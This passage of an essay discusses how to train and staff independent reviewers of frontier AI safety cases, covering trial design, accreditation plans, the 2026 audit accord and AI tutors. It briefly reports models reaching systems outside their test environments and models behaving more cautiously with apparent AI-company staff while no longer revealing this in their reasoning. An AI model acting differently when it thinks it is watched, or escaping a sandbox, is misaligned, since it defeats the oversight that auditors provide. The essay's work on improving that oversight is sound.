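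A rise to 45% may also be too much to hope for. The lasting benefit of the *BMJ* training was about half an error out of nine, or 6 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 36% would take about 960 judgments in each group. Each group would need 96 reviewers if the judgments were independent, or 183 if they had a correlation of 0.1. Few organisations could find 366 people who review frontier AI safety cases, so a trial of that size would have to include engineers or students who are new to the work. Testing everyone before the course as well would help, because the organisation could adjust for each person's initial skill.

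Reviewers will also report flaws that nobody planted, and the scoring has to allow for them. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five AI models checked tests used to grade AI agents, and all of them noticed that one official solution dropped two samples, which the instructions didn't mention. The experts hadn't marked this as a problem, probably because the solution's author knew there was a good reason for it. The models' findings were scored against the experts' revisions, so this one counted as a mismatch. In a trial of reviewers, someone who doesn't know which people took the course should judge each unexpected finding on its merits. Including a few cases without flaws would also show whether the course had made people raise more false alarms.

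### Flaws that nobody planted

The course is worth having only if people who get better at finding planted flaws also get better at finding accidental ones. This seems likely for some flaws. A missing premise leaves the same gap whether someone removed it on purpose or never thought of it, and a reviewer who learns to ask who was left out of the robot's trials can ask the same about any trial.

But planted flaws can have features that accidental ones lack. If a trainer changes one number in a test log, it may no longer match the total on another page, and trainees may learn to look for bad editing. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar worry about their models. Training a model to do one narrow thing changes a small part of it that investigators can interpret, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Trainers could reduce the problem by writing the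 whole safety case around the flaw, but they would still be limited to flaws they had thought of.

This uncertainty affects how many flaws a team should estimate it has missed. Suppose a team finds 45% of the planted flaws in a case, along with 12 accidental ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 27 accidental flaws and the team missed about 15. If accidental flaws are only half as easy to find, there were about 53 and the team missed about 41.

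The organisation could test for this by giving both groups an old case whose flaws were discovered later. Anthropic's early draft of its first risk report would be suitable if the company released it, because METR's questions about training led to corrections. However, some trainees will have read METR's reviews, and using them as the answer key would leave out anything METR missed. The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters would be a useful second case because its discovery did not depend on an outside reviewer. Trainees could read what Anthropic had written about the filters before the gap was discovered, and the organisers could see who asks whether the filters cover every use of the model.

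## Plans to train frontier AI reviewers without experienced teachers

Few people have ever reviewed a frontier AI safety case, but by late 2026 governments and AI companies wanted many more reviews. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on controlling frontier models. Under the accord, each company must bring in an auditor or evaluator for "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

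In early December, the companies agreed to each hire an outside auditor by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also agreed to put minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to check the controls against. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the agreement.

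Nobody can train a reviewer in four weeks, so the companies will have to hire people who already do similar work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is fair because the clause requires only that the auditor be independent.

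### What lawmakers want reviewers to decide

*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes one state law and several bills on outside audits, under which reviewers would decide quite different things.

| Plan | What the reviewer has to decide | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Signed, but voluntary |
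| Illinois law | Whether the company keeps its own promises | Passed in July |
| Massachusetts bill | Whether the company follows its safety practices, and how great the risk of catastrophe from its models is | In the state legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Whether the largest developers' practices are good enough | Unlikely to pass in the current Congress |

The accord and the Illinois law call for much the same work as checking the hospital robot's test logs. Such work can be valuable, and someone checking whether Anthropic's biological weapons filters worked as intended might well have found that they didn't cover the contractor chats. But a company that promised too little can keep every promise and still be dangerous. Britain's independent safety assessors have argued for decades about whether their job is to check the paperwork or judge the system, and the accord's wording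 is closer to checking the paperwork.

The Massachusetts bill requires much more: a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, with access to models before release. The evaluators would have to judge how dangerous a model is, which is the hardest judgment to learn from experience.

### How many reviewers are missing

Irwin reports that there aren't enough people with the right skills to staff a regime as demanding as the Massachusetts one, and that training them may take longer than many people realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of these skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser, of a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called the problem serious but not insurmountable.

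The size of the shortage depends a lot on how deep the reviews go. Suppose six companies each need a risk evaluation three times a year. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so 18 such reviews would take 72 person-months, or six people working full time for a year. That many reviewers probably exist already. But the DeepMind reviewers worked mostly from a published paper, whereas METR is assigning six staff to work inside Anthropic. Doing the same at six companies would take 36 people, not counting those needed for yearly compliance audits or for smaller developers. They would also have to come from the small group of people the developers want to hire.

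Training time for a reviewer depends just as much on the job. Someone could probably learn in weeks to check whether a test log covers the current version of a model. A US nuclear inspector gets up to two years to qualify, and a new nuclear weapon designer needed five years to become useful. Both had experienced people to learn from, and the designer also had weapons tests.

Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that would let the government do some of the auditing until there are enough independent organisations. This might help in the meantime, but it doesn't by itself produce more reviewers, because the government would be recruiting from the same small group. Britain's offshore regulator was in a better position in 1991 because it could borrow inspectors who already knew platforms, mines and chemical plants.

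### Accreditation, certificates and assigned work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for the profession. It proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims and to compare their practices with relevant standards. Some of the contributors work for organisations that already review frontier AI, including METR and SaferAI, so they know the work but also stand to benefit if there is more of it.

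Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialities. The endorsements are a sensible response to fractionated expertise. Someone who is good at testing whether a model can help a hacker may be poor at judging how a company makes decisions, and a single certificate would not show the difference. An organisation that lacks some of the expertise an audit needs could subcontract or form a consortium.

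They also divide audits into four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which they describe as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next level, the auditor uses more private information and examines the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to their conclusions. Audits at the top two levels aren't feasible yet, so nobody can have experience of doing them.

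These levels require different skills. A reviewer who relies on the company's documents needs to notice that everyone in the robot's trials was standing. One who doesn't trust the documents has to work out which corridor to visit, whom to interview and which files might be missing. Someone could be excellent at reading safety cases for years without learning to investigate in this way, so a certificate for one level should not count automatically towards the next.

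A separate body would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of how good audits are. Those assessments may be the most useful part of the plan for training, because a new profession could use them to record, from its first audit, what its reviewers miss.

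The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses more on who chooses the reviewer. Auditors would have to meet minimum benchmarks to be accredited. A federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that opt in, would then assign them to audits so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

Assigning auditors to developers could help beginners too. A developer choosing for itself will usually prefer an auditor with a long record, and a new firm can't build a record if nobody hires it. A clearinghouse could give the new firm a small audit or pair it with an established one. It could also quietly assign the same safety case to two teams and compare their findings, which would have been a cheap way to investigate complaints that Australia's offshore assessors were inconsistent. But companies that expect an unfavourable audit have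 the most reason to stay out of an opt-in scheme.

Britain's plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), starts from the size of the market. It counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thinks that contribution could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government removes barriers to the use of AI. Independent firms are a fairly small part of the market. The figures cover assurance for all kinds of AI, so they are little help in estimating how many people could review a frontier safety case.

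Growth on that scale would make apprenticeship difficult. An increase from £1.01 billion to £18.8 billion in 11 years is about 30% a year. If the number of staff grew as fast and nobody left, more than half of them would always have less than three years' experience. The average mentor would have only slightly more experience than the person she was mentoring, and little time to teach.

### What could replace a master

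A master gives an apprentice suitable tasks, demonstrations, correction, standards and eventually permission to work alone. No single substitute provides all of these for frontier AI reviewers, but some are easier to replace than others.

Practice tasks are the easiest part to provide. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or parts of them, and the DeepMind reviewers have published theirs. A newcomer could read the developer's document first, write down every doubt, and only then read the professional review. Much of the evidence behind METR's November review is secret, which leaves at most five documents to practise on. At the DeepMind reviewers' pace of about 13 working days each, all five would take around three months. That is a respectable course, but far smaller than one with forty old cases, and a newcomer who agreed with METR every time would also have learned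 its mistakes.

If ten newcomers repeat the same METR review and nine miss a problem that METR found, that problem is a good candidate for teaching. If several independently raise a doubt that METR didn't, someone should check whether METR missed a problem.

Demonstration is harder, because a published review shows what the reviewers concluded but not the hours they spent on doubts that led to no finding. METR's staff could record themselves thinking aloud about a public document, as cognitive apprenticeship recommends. They couldn't easily do this with Anthropic's private files, where reviewers now make more of the interesting judgments. The nuclear weapons laboratories solved this problem by teaching only people with clearance. Developers could similarly let each embedded team bring a trainee, although they may be reluctant to show their secrets to someone who is there mainly to learn.

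Newcomers can correct many of one another's mistakes. Another beginner can often catch a misreading or point out earlier work, and these corrections would have settled about a quarter of the disagreements in the TASTE study. Peers are much less help with mistakes they all make, and people who entered the field in the same year, from the same few courses, will probably share many of them.

Reviewers can experiment on a frontier AI system quickly and as often as they like, which is an advantage over nuclear weapons and oil platforms. A trainee could read a safety case's claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request, predict how often it will refuse when the wording changes, and test her prediction the same afternoon. After a few hundred predictions, her teachers would know how well she understands the model and how far to trust her when she says she is 90% sure. They wouldn't have to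 infer her understanding from her CV or from how fluently she talks to a board. The exercise resembles the practice at Los Alamos of estimating an answer before running the simulation, and the short course that improved political forecasts. It works only for behaviour common enough to appear in an afternoon of testing, so she can't use it to learn to predict a catastrophe that has never happened.

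Incidents can provide some of the missing feedback. According to Mascellino, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment. After each incident, an organisation could check whether a careful reader of the company's earlier documents about its safeguards could have foreseen the problem. Sometimes no reader could have, and trainees should learn that too. To limit hindsight bias, the organisation should mix these documents with others from periods with no known incidents, and not tell trainees which are which.

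### Borrowed standards

Standards are the hardest thing to replace, because someone has to know how long to keep looking and which doubts matter. Veterans of other industries have learned this, but for systems that change slowly. An aviation assessor used to spending a year on a case may be right that a review of an AI model needs a year too, but the developer will have replaced the model by then.

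Former AI developers know how long their own tests took and which ones their colleagues never fully trusted. They would also know to ask whether a model's written reasoning had been rewarded in training, as METR did. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. This protects independence, but a developer's engineer who had to wait a year before auditing would arrive with year-old knowledge of a fast-moving field. A narrower rule might work better. It could let her audit other companies immediately but not her old employer, though she might still hold shares in that employer or hope to return to it.

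Access to a company's staff may make up for some of a reviewer's missing experience. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff. A beginner can ask an engineer why a log stops halfway through, and the answer may teach her what an experienced reviewer would have. But the engineer works for the company under review. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards both worry that auditors who sit beside the staff will come to see things as they do, which Edwards calls "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Staff are therefore best placed to teach an embedded reviewer, but she should be more wary of adopting their standards than anyone else's.

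A certification scheme needs a way to choose its first examiners. An accreditation body could give exercises with known answers to everyone who wants to be an examiner, and appoint the highest scorers. The usual approach is to appoint respected people and let them certify everyone else, but they would pass on whatever they overlook to the rest of the profession. Some well-known people would probably do badly on the exercises, and might decline to take part for that reason, but it would be better to discover their weaknesses before they had certified 200 others.

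### Whose experience counts

People from at least three backgrounds could claim to be the best people to review frontier AI. Safety engineers know how to argue that a dangerous system is safe enough, AI researchers know how models behave, and assurance professionals such as Desai's staff know how to examine a company's controls and records. Desai thinks that AI audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

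Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree most sharply. A safety engineer can point out that testing a finished product never shows that rare failures are rare enough. The engineer can also ask, as the DeepMind reviewers did, for a list of hazards and evidence that the developer built the system carefully.

An AI researcher could reply that the demand assumes knowledge nobody has. Engineers know how to make a good brake much better than anyone knows how to train a model that won't deceive people, so evidence that the developer followed a careful process is worth less for a model than for a brake. A list of hazards could also be misleading, because it would look complete when the field is too young for anyone to know what belongs on it.

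I think the researcher is right about the evidence, but the engineer has a good answer. If careful training is weak evidence and testing can't rule out rare failures, the developer has less evidence than an aircraft manufacturer and should claim less. An openly incomplete hazard list is still useful, because a reviewer can see what the developer considered and start from there.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the serious flaws are mostly in the argument or in the experiments. Experience with any kind of safety case should help a reviewer find flaws in the argument, such as a test that covers less than the claim, but someone who has never trained a model will miss flaws in the experiments. METR found both kinds in its reviews. Its reviewers needed to know about training to see why rewards for written reasoning mattered, but a good social scientist who knew nothing about AI could have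 seen what was wrong with Anthropic's staff survey.

Chiodo proposes an audit team with a counterpart for every job on the developer's team. He told Krywko that auditors can't examine the work of any role missing from their own team. That claim seems too strong, given how much METR found wrong with the survey. Matching the developer's team could also reproduce its gaps. If the company that built the hospital robot employed no nurses, the audit team would have none either, and nobody would mention patients on the floor. A review team probably needs most of the developer's specialities and at least one that the developer lacked.

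An organisation could investigate all this with a few known-answer exercises. It could give the same flawed cases to safety engineers, AI researchers and assurance professionals, and record which flaws each group found. If the groups found different flaws, mixed teams would be worthwhile. If the AI researchers found nearly everything the others did, it might be enough to give AI researchers a short course in safety arguments.

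### How long a learned cue lasts

Reviewers of frontier AI have to learn from systems that developers replace within months, so the cues they learn may stop working. By contrast, someone who learned to tell male chicks from female ones in 1950 could still use the same cue in 1990, because chicks hadn't changed.

Krywko reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing whom the models thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. In newer models that is "no longer visible", said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

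A reviewer who had learned to look for this sign would now be worse off than one who had never heard of it. Suppose an older model that recognised its tester said so in its reasoning half the time, and never said so when it didn't recognise her. Finding no mention was then twice as likely if the model hadn't recognised her, so it was mild evidence that the test was fair. If a newer model never mentions recognising her, finding no mention is equally likely either way. But she will still feel reassured, and she won't learn from any accident or complaint that the sign no longer works.

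The result also complicates learning from inside a company. If models are more careful with people who appear to work for an AI company, an embedded reviewer may spend months studying a model that behaves a little better with her than with the public.

Other cues should last much longer. A test that leaves out the people most at risk is flawed whatever model it concerns, and so is a survey with no way to answer "almost certainly not". These cues are about arguments and evidence, and the way people write and read those changes slowly. Cues about the telltale behavior of a particular model are useful mainly for reviewing that model.

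Anyone building a course therefore has to ask how quickly each part will become outdated. Suppose interviewing experts and writing the lessons takes six months, and half of the cues about models that still work stop working each year. About 71% of the cues would still work on the first day of the course, and about 35% a year later. Nobody has measured the true rate, but someone could estimate it by rechecking each cue whenever a new model comes out. Teachers could then spend most of the course on lasting cues and keep the rest in a short list, which they update with the date each cue last worked.

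Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each conclusion to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Writing those conditions is also good training, because a reviewer who has to say what would make her conclusion wrong knows what to watch for and is more likely to find out if it was wrong.

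### AI tutors and assistants

AI could do some of the teaching that people are too few or too busy to do. The Sherlock tutor, a much simpler program than a modern language model, did this for Air Force technicians. A modern model could write a safety case for an invented hospital robot, plant three flaws in it, mark the trainee's answer within minutes and write a harder case overnight. It could also plant the same flaw in ten different ways, so that trainees learned to spot more than one version of it.

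It would be unwise to let a model decide whether a trainee's unexpected objection is a good one, because even the best model in the TASTE study was a poor guide to what experienced researchers thought. A tutor that knows which flaws are present can reliably mark objections about those flaws, and a person can judge the rest. It would also be better if the tutor didn't come from a company whose safety cases the trainees will later review.

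Using AI to assist with real reviews is more contentious. An AI assistant can read everything, including the appendix that a tired reviewer skips, and QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod disaster shows how valuable that is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for a company to share directly.

The worry is that a reviewer who starts from an AI's list of problems will look only for problems like those on the list. This narrowing has been called a "competence shadow". A little arithmetic shows how it could do harm even if everything on the list is correct. If the AI finds a share a of the hazards, and the reviewer then finds a share s of those it missed, together they find

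a + (1 − a) × s

Suppose a case has ten serious hazards and a reviewer working alone would find five. If she reads the AI's list first, she finds only one in five of the hazards the AI missed, compared with half if she writes her own list first.

| Hazards the AI finds | Total if she reads its list first | Total if she writes her own list first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 6 of 10 | 6.8 | 8 |

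With the weaker assistant, she does worse by reading the list first than by having no assistant. With the stronger one, she gains either way, but gains more by working alone first. The right-hand column is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that hazards that are easy for the AI to find are no easier than others for her to find, whereas in practice both would find the obvious ones.

This model shows what would follow if people stopped looking, but it isn't evidence that they do, and the drop from one in two to one in five is invented. There are some hints that such a drop happens. The AI agent that investigated models with hidden behaviours asked fewer questions after reading summaries, and ShadowBox's ready-made options act as strong prompts. But neither study involved people reviewing safety cases. An AI's list could also have the opposite effect, since an unexpected item might remind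 a reviewer of others.

A trial could settle this with fairly little effort by giving half the reviewers the AI's list at the start and the other half the same list after they had written their own. Until someone runs that trial, it is safer for reviewers to write their own list first. Doing so takes little time, and the DeepMind reviewers' early notes contained good doubts that they later forgot.

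AI assistants may also change what beginners get to practise. Assistants are best at checking logs and counting open hazards, which are also the jobs a senior reviewer would normally give to someone in her first month. If an organisation leaves all of this work to the assistant, it will save money now, but in five years it will have fewer people who can tell when the assistant is wrong. The organisation could have each trainee do some of these checks by hand and compare her results with the assistant's. When the results differ, she can usually find out which is wrong by opening the log.
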